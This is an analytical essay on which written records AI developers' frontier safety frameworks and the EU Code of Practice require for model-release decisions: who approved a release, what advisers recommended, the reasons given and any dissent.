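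In section 2.5 of its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI makes a broader commitment to document "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The justification must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. Recommendations from the SAG and external experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate".

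The clause applies whether or not a deployment is major. It also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, because the newer document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It covers harmful manipulation too, such as operations to influence elections, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

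The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the concern is a model that gets around human oversight. OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable residual risk may be approved for continued development and internal use "where applicable", but readers can't assume that the company justifies every decision to continue a training run in writing.

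The conditions are probably the most useful part of the clause. For the imagined cyber model, the justification might be that the refusals are hard to get past and that only vetted security firms can switch them off. It could stop being valid if somebody published a prompt that defeated the refusals, if OpenAI let any customer fine-tune the model, or if further training made the model much better at finding flaws. Because these conditions are in writing, OpenAI cannot easily claim later that it relied on something else. If one of them occurred on 1 June and OpenAI did nothing until August, an auditor could see the delay.

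At least for models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess a model's risks and update its Model Report (which contains the assessment results) as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks has been materially undermined. Its examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses that materially increase the risk, and serious incidents. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models.

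However, justifying a risk as acceptable is separate from deciding to release the model. A company can accept the risk and still hold the model back because it is too expensive to run. In section 2.5, OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved", but doesn't say who approves it. It refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, where the decision-maker is again the chief executive or a designee.

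The clause also doesn't specify who writes the justification or when. If safety staff write it before the decision, it is closer to advice, which the chief executive might accept in full or depart from for quite different reasons. If staff write it afterwards, it may be an honest record of what the chief executive told them or their best guess at the reasons. The phrase "as available and appropriate" would also fit a decision made without the SAG, since no recommendation would be available. The justification is therefore useful because it could exist even when there was no SAG reasoning to document.

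### "May be reviewed"

In November 2026 OpenAI described the SAG's role in weaker terms, saying that the company's determinations about research, employee use and public release "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee.

Read on its own, the phrase would make the SAG's involvement optional even for a public release. If OpenAI chose not to consult the group, it would have no SAG reasoning to document.

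A narrower reading is more likely. The sentence covers all three stages, including research in sealed-off environments, where the Preparedness Framework often doesn't apply, so "may" would be accurate even if the SAG still reviewed every covered deployment. The framework still makes the SAG responsible for those reviews, and a general sentence in a blog post doesn't change that. To change the framework, the SAG reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

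Even so, OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the wording could be an early sign of a smaller role for the SAG. The new version should make this clear if it lists the decisions that must go to the group. For now, someone who found a stage approval with no SAG recommendation could not tell whether the recommendation was missing from the record or had never been required.

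### A Risk Report from draft to approval

At Anthropic, the advice comes from the experts who draft the Risk Report, the colleagues who criticise the draft and, usually, trusted outsiders. The table of contents of the August 2026 report also lists a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, of the misalignment assessment. Naming Claude as the reviewer is important because a model is a questionable judge of whether models like it are safe, and readers who know that Claude wrote the comments can give them less weight.

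Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. These are different questions, because an officer could think that the experts had analysed the risk well and still think that the company should not take it. If the record contained only an approval of "the report", a reader would have to infer that the officers had also approved the plans.

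After approving the report, the two officers must promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The policy does not specify how they share their decisions. An email would be enough and, on a literal reading, a conversation would be too. But they would probably send a written message, since they have to send a long report and comments at the same time.

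Sending the feedback to the board and the Trust is the best provision in either company's text for preserving disagreement, because it shows them what critics inside Anthropic thought of the report. OpenAI has not promised to record a split within the SAG. Much still depends on how Anthropic handles the comments, since the policy doesn't require it to name the critics or pass on their words unedited. The policy also allows staff to improve the report in response to the feedback, which is sensible but can make the record confusing. If a colleague objected to an optimistic estimate and the experts corrected it, the board might receive an objection to something no longer in the report. Keeping the earlier draft would solve this, but the policy does not expressly require it.

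Outside reviewers can dissent more publicly, though usually too late to influence the decision. In a formal external review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must say whether it disagrees with any key claim, and why. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete these reviews before the board and the Trust look at the report.

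When METR reviewed the August report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's post. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material.

### Weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic calls its written reasons a risk-benefit determination. The Risk Report must explain "whether, and if so why" the company believes that the benefits justify the risks it has identified. For the imagined cyber model, the benefit might be that hospitals and banks could find flaws in their own systems before criminals did. The risk might be that one criminal in a thousand got past the safeguards. No formula converts these into the same unit, and the policy doesn't prescribe one, so readers need to see how Anthropic weighed them.

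Anthropic has to discuss what the world gains in return for the risk. This goes further than OpenAI's requirement to explain why a risk is acceptable, which OpenAI could meet by arguing that the risk is small. A company that had to write down the benefits and risks of each new model might notice that the benefits were shrinking while the risks grew.

However, the experts write the first version before the chief executive and the RSO have decided. Once the officers approve the report, the company can fairly treat its reasoning as theirs, much as a minister who signs a civil servant's letter takes responsibility for it. But their approval doesn't prove that the reasoning persuaded them. The approval also covers the whole report, so the determination may not show why Anthropic released a particular model.

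If a marginal risk argument (that Anthropic's models add little to existing danger) plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This means that silence doesn't count as consent, but the two bodies don't have to write down their own reasons.

The threshold is lower for the comparison with competitors, which the report must include when industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies even "partly" on such an argument. If the argument played only a minor role in the decision, the report would include the comparison, but the chief executive and the RSO could approve it alone.

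The policy doesn't expressly assign the decision about which case applies, but it makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it. The RSO may therefore have to judge whether their own approval is enough. An honest officer can do this well, and the board and the Trust would see the report afterwards and could object. A short note on why the officer thought the argument did or did not play a major role would still help, because that judgement determines who makes the final decision.

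### Reasons for saying no

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly require reasons for decisions to go ahead. OpenAI publishes its reasoning for deployments and documents why it accepts a risk. Anthropic must disclose whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, "if so why", which means it doesn't have to give reasons if it believes they don't.

This makes sense up to a point, since an unreleased model harms far fewer people. But a company can later reverse a refusal. If it held back a model in November because its monitors were too slow and released it in February, a reader would want to know whether the monitors had become faster or the company had changed its mind. Without a record of the first decision, the February release would look like an ordinary one.

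Companies sometimes explain a delay anyway. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training (the first and largest phase of training) of its next model from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training, and that it needed time to strengthen the protection of its model weights and the model's alignment. He added that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

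The post has a named author, gives a clear reason, and rules out an explanation that readers might have guessed. Anthropic's policy did not expressly require the post. But a chief executive is under much less pressure when explaining a popular decision in a public essay than when explaining why he rejected his advisers' warning, and the duty to give reasons is most useful in the second situation.

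### Four hard cases

The table covers four difficult situations and shows which of the six questions about a decision a later reader could answer in each. The reader can see only the documents that the two companies have expressly promised to write, including internal ones. In the last column, the reader has only the justification from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

| Question | OpenAI's leadership overrules the SAG | A delegate decides at OpenAI | Two officers approve at Anthropic | OpenAI's justification has no name |
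|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company know? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as of the coverage date | In part |
| What did its advisers recommend? | Yes | Yes, if the SAG took part | In part, from the feedback | Perhaps |
| Who took the final decision? | Only "leadership" | Not by name | Yes, by their posts | No |
| When? | No | No | Roughly | No |
| For what reasons? | In part | In part | Yes, for the report as a whole | Why the risk was acceptable |
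| Who disagreed? | The SAG as a group | No | In part, from the feedback | No |

**Leadership overrules its advisers.** Suppose the SAG finds the cyber model's safeguards insufficient and recommends waiting for better monitors. OpenAI's newest monitors check every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, and Constantin reports that they add roughly 20 per cent to the computing power required. The chief executive releases the model on 10 March without waiting.

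A reader could find the SAG's recommendation, see that the release went ahead without the new monitors, and infer that the leadership had overruled its advisers. The public release date would also show the latest day the chief executive could have decided. But the reader would still not know whether the decision complied with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If the chief executive sincerely believed that the old monitors were good enough, the framework allows him to overrule the SAG. But he broke the promise if he agreed that they were too weak and did not want to pay for the extra computing power.

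OpenAI's written justification should help, because it has to explain why the risk was acceptable. But OpenAI promises only that the SAG's recommendations will inform the justification as appropriate. It does not expressly promise to state that the leadership rejected them or to answer the SAG's argument. The chief executive could close this gap with one signed and dated paragraph saying that he had read the recommendation, disagreed with it and relied on particular test results instead.

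At Anthropic, the same conflict would look different because no single body is responsible for recommending for or against a release. The closest equivalent would be a case where experts conclude in their draft that the risks are not justified. The officers could ask them to revise it, and the board would then receive a version containing the officers' conclusion. The original conclusion would survive only if colleagues had mentioned it in their feedback or somebody had kept the draft. The record would be much better if colleagues criticised the draft and the officers approved it unchanged, because the board and the Trust would receive the criticism together with the report.

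The chief executive of OpenAI can designate someone else to exercise the leadership's authority, which is practical for a company that releases models often. But OpenAI doesn't expressly require the designation to be in writing, to have an end date or to be limited to certain models. A reader who found an approval from a vice-president would need other documents to establish whether that person had the authority to give it.

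The delegate could be one of the advisers. The SAG consists of company leaders, and the framework does not expressly bar the chief executive from designating its chair, who could then recommend a release and also approve it. Readers could tell from the SAG's record that it had given advice, and from the release that someone had agreed, but not that the same person had done both. A record that named the adviser and the approver would reveal this.

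Anthropic's approval procedure does not mention delegates. The policy names the chief executive and the RSO, and on a strict reading both have to approve the Risk Report themselves. This makes it easier to identify who decided, but the policy doesn't cover what happens if one of them is ill or has resigned. The RSO also makes judgement calls on interpreting the policy, so might decide whether a deputy could sign, and a reader would need a record of that decision too.

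Anthropic's chief executive and RSO jointly approve Risk Reports, so a reader who knows when a report was approved can look up who held the two posts. The policy doesn't require the report to include the approval date, but the coverage and publication dates narrow it down, since Anthropic must publish within 30 days of the coverage date. Anthropic also commissions an outside review roughly once a year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer would presumably want proof that both officers approved the report, which gives the company a practical reason to keep dated approvals.

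The chief executive and the RSO could honestly approve the same report for different reasons, and their shared approval might not show this. The chief executive might have decided to go ahead because of the benefits to medical research, and the RSO because the safeguards were strong. If the safeguards turned out to be weak, the RSO's reason would no longer hold but the chief executive's would, and the board would want to know this before deciding what to do next. The policy does not expressly require separate statements of their reasons.

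The policy also has no rule for a deadlock. Since it requires a determination by both officers, the natural reading is that one refusal would stop the approval. Suppose the RSO first refused, then agreed after the experts added a new safeguard. The final report would describe the safeguard, but it might not say that the company added it because the RSO objected. If the report left that out, readers would miss good evidence that requiring both officers' approval was useful.

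**The word "we" leaves unclear who is giving a justification.** In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in a sentence that begins "We now believe". "We" could mean the SAG, which determines under the Preparedness Framework whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it could also mean the leadership, the staff who ran the tests or the company as a whole. The justification clause in the Frontier Governance Framework also uses "we" for whoever documents why the risk is acceptable.

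Arguably, the person who approved a decision doesn't need to be named. A company is responsible for its products whoever approved them, and OpenAI identifies OpenAI OpCo LLC as the entity that has to comply with California's statute and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one covered by the EU Code of Practice, so a regulator knows which company to contact. Staff may also write more candidly if they don't expect their names to be made public.

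But if the record attributes the decision only to the company, an investigator won't know whom to ask whether the decision-maker had seen the SAG's warning. A name would also let the investigator check whether the author of the justification had the authority to accept the risk or was describing someone else's decision. OpenAI could protect its staff by keeping the name in the internal document and leaving it out of the public one.

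## What other developers' frameworks require to be written down

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all require staff to report or document at least some evidence about the risks of their most capable models. None of the five expressly requires an internal record of the final approval. Meta promises to publish its reasons for releasing a model, and Microsoft's decision-makers receive a recommendation that sets out the case for release. The documents promised by Google DeepMind, Amazon and xAI would contain evidence and perhaps an argument, but probably nothing written by the person who gave the final approval.

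Whether a company has committed to keeping a written record depends largely on the verb it uses. A promise to "document", "submit" or "publish" something requires a document. A promise to "review" or "approve" requires only that the review or approval take place, so a vice-president could approve a release orally in a meeting without breaking it. A promise to "report" requires telling someone, but not necessarily in writing, because an engineer can report a test result by telephone.

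Four of the five texts are dated 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's document, dates from February. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached version 2 on 7 April, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has no date or version number, but it existed by March 2025, when METR's *Common Elements* (2025) covered it.

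### Evidence on paper

Microsoft has the most detailed rule about test results. Staff first screen a model with general benchmarks for abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model is at the frontier, they test it in more depth for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks, and rate the risk from each as low, medium, high or critical. They document these evaluations "in a consistent fashion", recording the assumptions, method and results, how robust the method is, and any concerns about its validity.

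For the imagined cyber model, the testers might write that it broke into a practice network in four runs out of ten, but that nobody was defending the network. Knowing that the network was undefended would help a reader judge how far the result applies to a real bank. OpenAI asks for the notable limitations of its evidence in the Safeguards Report as a whole, while Microsoft asks for them for each evaluation, which makes a weakness in one test less likely to be left out of a summary.

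xAI covers more ground in a single sentence, in which it promises that the results of its risk assessment and mitigation "will be documented". It doesn't specify the contents, the author or a deadline. xAI goes through its full process at least once a year. It makes evaluation a condition of public release, but when it releases an updated model it promises only that it "may" run smaller tests, so an update could add little to the file.

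How much xAI has promised depends on what counts as a result. One step in its process is a determination that the risks are acceptable. If that determination is a result, xAI has promised to record that it accepted the risk, which would be more than Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Amazon expressly promise. But xAI could keep this promise with a page of test scores that ended with the words "risks acceptable", without naming anyone or giving a reason.

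If an evaluation shows that a model exceeds a Critical Capability Threshold, Amazon requires the team that ran it to report this to senior leadership, namely the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed the model. Leaders later review a "safeguards evaluation report". If the model stays below the threshold, Amazon reviews the results during the launch process and publishes information about the evaluation at launch, but it does not expressly require the team to report the results to senior leadership.

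A model that falls just short of a threshold could therefore leave fewer written records inside the company than one that clearly meets it, although a later reader might have more questions about the first. Amazon's cyberattack threshold is met by a model that would enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The imagined cyber model might help such a person find the vulnerabilities but automate only half of the attack. Whoever judged that it fell short of the threshold would have made the most important decision about the model without having to send the leadership a report.

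Google DeepMind requires a safety case only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), its main type of capability threshold. The company defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level. Staff might argue that the model's refusals withstood expert attack, or that rival models with the same abilities have weaker safeguards. In April 2026 the company introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model that reaches one of these but no CCL needs a residual risk assessment instead of a safety case.

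Google DeepMind does not expressly require a written safety case. But staff must submit material updates to the safety case for review, which would be hard to do if it were only spoken, so it is reasonable to treat it as a document.

Meta describes its risk assessment as "documenting mitigation strategies and residual risks", which matter most to a release decision. Meta publishes the test results in the preparedness report that accompanies a major release.

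### Advice and approval

Microsoft sends documentation and a recommendation to the Executive Officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. The documentation covers the model's capabilities before and after safeguards. The recommendation must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk, and that the safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy deployment. The change log for the February 2026 revision lists no change to this procedure.

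Microsoft's framework has the clearest requirement for advice of the five. The requirement resembles OpenAI's process, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gives the leadership its recommendation and rationale. But Microsoft doesn't identify who writes the recommendation, or require the writer to include the best argument against release or mention a colleague who disagreed. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough, but it doesn't specify a document for that outcome.

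The officers "make the final decision" on whether to approve the recommendation. They must also judge whether the people who wrote it made "a good faith attempt" to find out what the model can do. This duty is unusual because executives must check the honesty of the work as well as its conclusion. An officer who suspected that the testers had stopped at the first reassuring result would have grounds to refuse. But Microsoft doesn't expressly require the officers to record either judgement. If they rejected the recommendation, a later reader might find a strong case for releasing a model that wasn't released, and would have to guess whether the officers had doubted the evidence or cancelled the product for commercial reasons.

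Before Google DeepMind externally deploys a model that has reached one of its framework's thresholds, "the appropriate governance function" must determine that the residual risk is acceptable. The company does not identify this function, which could be a committee or a single executive and could differ between models. The framework covers the safety argument and its approval, but has no clause about recording the approval.

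This could matter even if the safety case survives. Suppose the governance function accepts a safety case on 4 May and Google releases the model on 6 May. In June, staff revise the safety case because a customer has found a new way to get past the model's refusals. If Google kept only the latest version, an investigator would find the June version and might assume that the approvers had relied on it in May. A dated approval that identified the version would prevent this mistake.

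Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added a governance section of a few sentences. Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities "are clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but does not publish the allocation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the update as an improvement overall but calls this section "thin", which seems fair given that omission.

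Amazon's senior leadership approves the safeguards before deployment and reviews the evaluation of those safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". Amazon does not expressly say who approves the release itself, though senior leadership probably does. One of the three recipients of the initial report is the executive whose team developed the model, and that person may have promised customers a launch date. Without a record of who took part in the decision, a reader could not tell whether the security chief had agreed or had only received the report.

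Amazon logs physical access to its data centres and keeps the records for at least ten years. Employees who don't work there every day must apply for temporary access and give a valid business justification. Amazon makes no comparable promise in its framework about the people who approve a model.

Meta names its decision-makers by job title. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide how much risk a model poses before safeguards. The Chief AI Officer "or" the Director then decides whether to ask for more testing, require better safeguards or approve the model. But Meta writes in its accountability section that deployment happens with the approval of the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director, so it is unclear whether the Director can approve a release alone. Perhaps the Director handles routine cases under a general authorisation, but an approval with only the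 Director's name on it would need another document to show it was valid.

At Meta, the same two people therefore rate the danger and decide on the release, whereas at OpenAI the SAG rates the danger. If Meta recorded and dated the two judgements separately, a reader could check that the officers had rated the danger before considering the release.

xAI does not name a final decider. It writes that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", without identifying whose judgement this is. It also designates "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing the risks it has identified and watching for critical incidents. But it does not give them authority over releases, so a reader who knew the name of the risk owner for cyberattack would still not know who had approved the model.

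### Reasons for a release

Of the five, Meta comes closest to requiring written reasons, through its preparedness reports. It promises to publish one each time it releases a frontier model widely in its products (a closed release) or releases the model's weights (an open release). The report must describe the "rationale for deployment decisions for each risk domain". The domains are currently cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. The report must also explain how Meta decided that the safeguards were adequate, and describe the internal process "that recommended the model for deployment". If Meta removes information from the report, it will explain why as far as it safely can.

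The promise is probably broader than OpenAI's, which covers only "major" deployments. Meta also gives a few numerical criteria that readers can compare with its rationale. In one example, a model with high biological risk must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, a test of questions that could support the development of biological weapons. It must do so at least 40 per cent of the time under each of a set of typical attacks on its safeguards. If Meta released a model that scored only 70 per cent on the first measure, readers would know to look for an explanation. But Meta calls these numbers illustrative and may change them.

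Meta's rationale became more important in April 2026 because the company removed two simple rules from its framework. In the earlier version, the measure for a model at the critical threshold was "Stop", and for one at the high threshold it was "Do not release". Meta now allows work on both to continue with sufficient safeguards. Readers could check whether Meta had followed the old rules by comparing a model's rating with the outcome, but now they also need to know why Meta considered the safeguards sufficient.

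Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) applies the new framework and concludes that the safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. It lists two teams as authors and one person, Summer Yue, as the contact. In the table of contents, the governance section begins on page 12 and the next section on page 13, so Meta's account of its internal process can't be long.

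The report is dated 28 April, twenty days after Meta introduced the model on 8 April, according to *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (Axios, 2026). Meta promises a report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so this timing may well be within its rules. But the report does not prove that anyone had written down the reasons by 8 April. It may draw on an internal record made before the launch, but a reader would need to see that record to be sure.

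Microsoft's advisers give the reasons in their recommendation, where they must argue that the benefits outweigh the risk. These remain the advisers' reasons unless the officers adopt them. Microsoft promises to publicly share the model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification, and the relevant evaluations, with some exceptions for safety and trade secrets. It does not promise to share the recommendation.

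Google DeepMind does not promise to write down its reasons, but one of its rules would be hard for staff to follow if nobody had. When they prepare an updated model, they must consider whether its new abilities could undermine "the justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Google DeepMind refers to this justification as though it already existed, while OpenAI uses almost the same words in its governance framework when it promises to document one.

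The justification for a model with a safety case is presumably the safety case itself, and for a model below every threshold it is that the model lacks the necessary abilities. Exceptions are harder to account for. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each CCL but accepts less if it "otherwise" assesses the security as adequate, for example because the security matches that of similar models elsewhere. It may also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Outsiders would particularly want written reasons for both decisions, but the framework does not expressly require them.

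### Decisions that need little or no paper

The five companies' promises focus on release and are weaker or absent for some decisions made earlier or on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind requires a decision by its governance function before some internal uses, such as having a model automate AI research, but only if the model has reached a threshold for research ability or misalignment. A model that has reached only the cyberattack threshold can go into internal use without such a decision, because the company believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

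Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that hasn't reached any threshold "will be deemed" to pose an acceptable risk. Nobody has to accept the risk, so there may be no approval to record. The important decision is then the finding that the model was below every threshold. Google DeepMind can also skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

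Meta does not promise a public report when it limits a model to its own staff or to vetted outsiders. It regularly assesses the catastrophic risks of internal use and gives the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". For trials with a small share of its users, Meta carries out a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones. It publishes the findings in the report for the later, wider release, so the public might never see them if Meta abandoned the model after the trial.

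Microsoft screens a model during and after the first phase of training, after further training, and before deployment, so staff can pause and review the model at each point. But the officers receive a recommendation only about deployment, so if staff continue training after a worrying result, the file could contain the result but not the decision to continue. It is also unclear whether the officers receive a recommendation for a model rated low or medium before safeguards, since Microsoft already allows such models to be deployed with appropriate safeguards.

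Amazon also evaluates models during training, but its main commitment is about public deployment. xAI makes the broadest commitment of the five, promising to continue developing a model, sell it or use it only if the systemic risks are acceptable. If its duty to document results covers each of these judgments, xAI would have to record decisions about training that the other four can leave unwritten.

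### The frameworks compared

The table shows what each company has expressly promised. "Not stated" means the framework has no such clause, whatever the company does in practice.

| Developer and text | Documented inputs | Written recommendation | Recorded decision | Written reasons | Final decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report | Draft report and internal feedback | Shared with the board and Trust; form not stated | Whether and why the benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and RSO |
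| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) and governance framework (May 2026) | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | SAG's decision and reasoning | Not stated | Public reasoning for major deployments; justification for accepting risk | Chief executive or designee |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Safety case at a CCL | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, apart from the safety case | A "governance function", not identified |
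| Meta, version 2 (7 April 2026) | Safeguards and residual risks | Not stated | Not stated | Published rationale for closed and open releases | Chief AI Officer, perhaps also the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | Evaluations and risk ratings | Yes, with the case for release | Not stated | Only those in the recommendation | Executive Officers or delegates |
| Amazon (no date) | Report if a threshold is exceeded; safeguards evaluation report | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Senior leadership, by implication |
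| xAI (30 June 2026) | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Not stated | Only if it counts as a "result" | Not stated | Not stated |

METR's comparison of twelve policies also covers NVIDIA, Cohere, G42 and Naver. Their absence from the table does not mean that their frameworks have no requirements for written records.

A company could improve its framework considerably by copying clauses from the others. Microsoft's notes on the weaknesses of each evaluation would show a later reader what the company knew, and OpenAI's duty to document advice would show what its advisers recommended. Anthropic's clause on two approvers would show which posts were responsible for the decision, and Meta's published rationale would show why the company went ahead. Anthropic's rule on sharing internal feedback with the board would also preserve some of the dissent. The reader would still not have an exact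 date of approval, because none of the seven companies expressly requires a dated approval for each model.

### What independent comparisons found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers' frameworks as a whole and estimates the score of an imaginary company that adopts every leading practice already in use among its peers. That company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18 per cent. The evaluators acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since other industries have had decades to develop their risk management.

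These percentages are for entire frameworks, so they don't rank the companies on record-keeping. The evaluators also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. For example, Google DeepMind promises to act only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the risk. An outsider who doesn't know which body that is can't check whether it made the decision.

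The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, made a related criticism in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026). It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked "clear decision authority". Based on the texts in the table, this criticism fits Google DeepMind and xAI best. It fits Meta less well, since Meta names two posts and leaves only the relationship between them unclear.

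Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compares the companies' decision-making more closely, setting their frameworks beside three measures from the EU Code of Practice. Measure 4.2 calls for companies to base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 8.1 calls for them to define, assign and document responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation.

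A company could satisfy Measure 8.1 with a good organisation chart, which would show who was supposed to decide but not what that person decided or why. A favourable result on this criterion would therefore provide little information about decision records. The comparison is also out of date, because four of the five developers whose frameworks it lists (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have since issued new versions. Meta's promise to publish its rationale, for instance, came five months after the comparison.

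METR mainly compares the elements that frameworks have in common. According to a footnote in its March 2025 edition, there was no consensus or clear framework for determining what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. If companies don't share a standard, a reader learns very little from a file that contains only the words "residual risk acceptable". One approver might have meant that the model would almost certainly not help anyone attack a hospital, and another that it would help no more than a rival's model. Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its framework, so METR is not a complete outsider to these texts.

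All of these comparisons rely largely or entirely on what companies publish. They can show that a promise is missing or vague, but a company that keeps excellent private records would still do badly if its public framework were poor.

### Three ways to read the silence

An investigator in 2028 may want to know who approved a model that one of these companies released in May 2026. If the company's framework at the time of release does not mention a record of the approval, there may be no record, the company may have kept one under another internal policy, or the law may have required one anyway.

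It is most plausible that nobody kept a record when a decision seemed minor at the time. For example, a team might have agreed in a short call that a model was comfortably below a threshold. A missing record is much less plausible for the release of a flagship model, which almost always leaves some trace in emails. But those emails can be ambiguous, since "good to go" might be the chief executive's approval or an engineer's report that the servers were ready.

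The investigator could test this reading by asking the company for its record of approving that one model. If the company were legally required to produce the record and could not, and the people involved gave different accounts of who had decided, there was probably never a proper record. A missing record alone would be weaker evidence, since the company might have deleted it after a year or two. A promise to create a record is therefore more useful with a promise to keep it, such as the one Amazon makes about records of access to its data centres.

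The frameworks contain several hints that companies keep records under other policies. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and lists a "record of adherence to the framework" among the information it may use. Microsoft subjects its framework to independent internal audit, and auditors usually ask for documents. Meta's mandatory, company-wide risk review verifies that safeguards are in place before a new launch. Amazon has made its framework part of a company-wide governance programme that gives the company "visibility" into adherence. xAI offers less, but mentions ongoing legal and compliance reviews.

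This is probably the right explanation for most important releases at the four large companies, but it may not fill every gap in the table. A launch system exists to show that the required steps took place, so it may hold a name, a date and a ticked box. The evidence would be in the safety team's files. The investigator could then find out who approved the model, when, and what was known about it, without learning why the approver thought the remaining risk was worth taking.

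To confirm this explanation, the investigator would need the other policy and proof that it was in force in May 2026. A completed approval form would be better, especially with a system timestamp from before the release. The public could learn something if an auditor reported asking for the approvals of, say, ten releases and finding nine. An assurance that the company has "robust governance" would not help, because a company with no approval forms could say the same.

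The law may also require what a framework omits, and a company might see no need to repeat a legal duty in its own policy. Microsoft says that its screening covers any model subject to frontier requirements under laws such as the EU AI Act and the statutes of California and New York. xAI writes that it designed its governance to meet applicable laws, and an earlier version of its framework, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), stated that it complied with California's.

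But a law about documentation may not cover particular decisions. The Californian statute, as published by CounselStack, defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". A company can meet this definition by writing down how it makes decisions in general. Other provisions determine whether it must also record a particular decision, so the investigator would have to find the exact duty and check that it applied to that company and model in May 2026.

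Even then, a legal duty would show only that the company should have kept a record. To find out whether it did, an investigator would have to request the document itself. If the company produced an approval, the investigator should also ask which rule, if any, required staff to write it. If a standing rule required it, similar approvals probably exist for other models, but an approval that a manager wrote on her own initiative may be the only one.

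## Records that laws and the EU Code of Practice require

For the May 2026 release, the investigator might find a legal duty in the EU AI Act, the Code of Practice or California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover that release. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the Code must explain in writing why they accepted a model's risks and how they decided to go ahead. None of these texts expressly requires a company to record the name of the individual who made the decision.

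### Reasons for proceeding under the EU Code

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in recital (j) why companies should keep records before anything goes wrong. Information that could explain a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of the incident. For example, if the monitors on the imagined cyber model deleted their alerts after 90 days and staff discovered an attack in its fourth month, the alerts from the attack's first days would be gone.

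Under Commitment 7, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
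- a description of how the company decided to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model.

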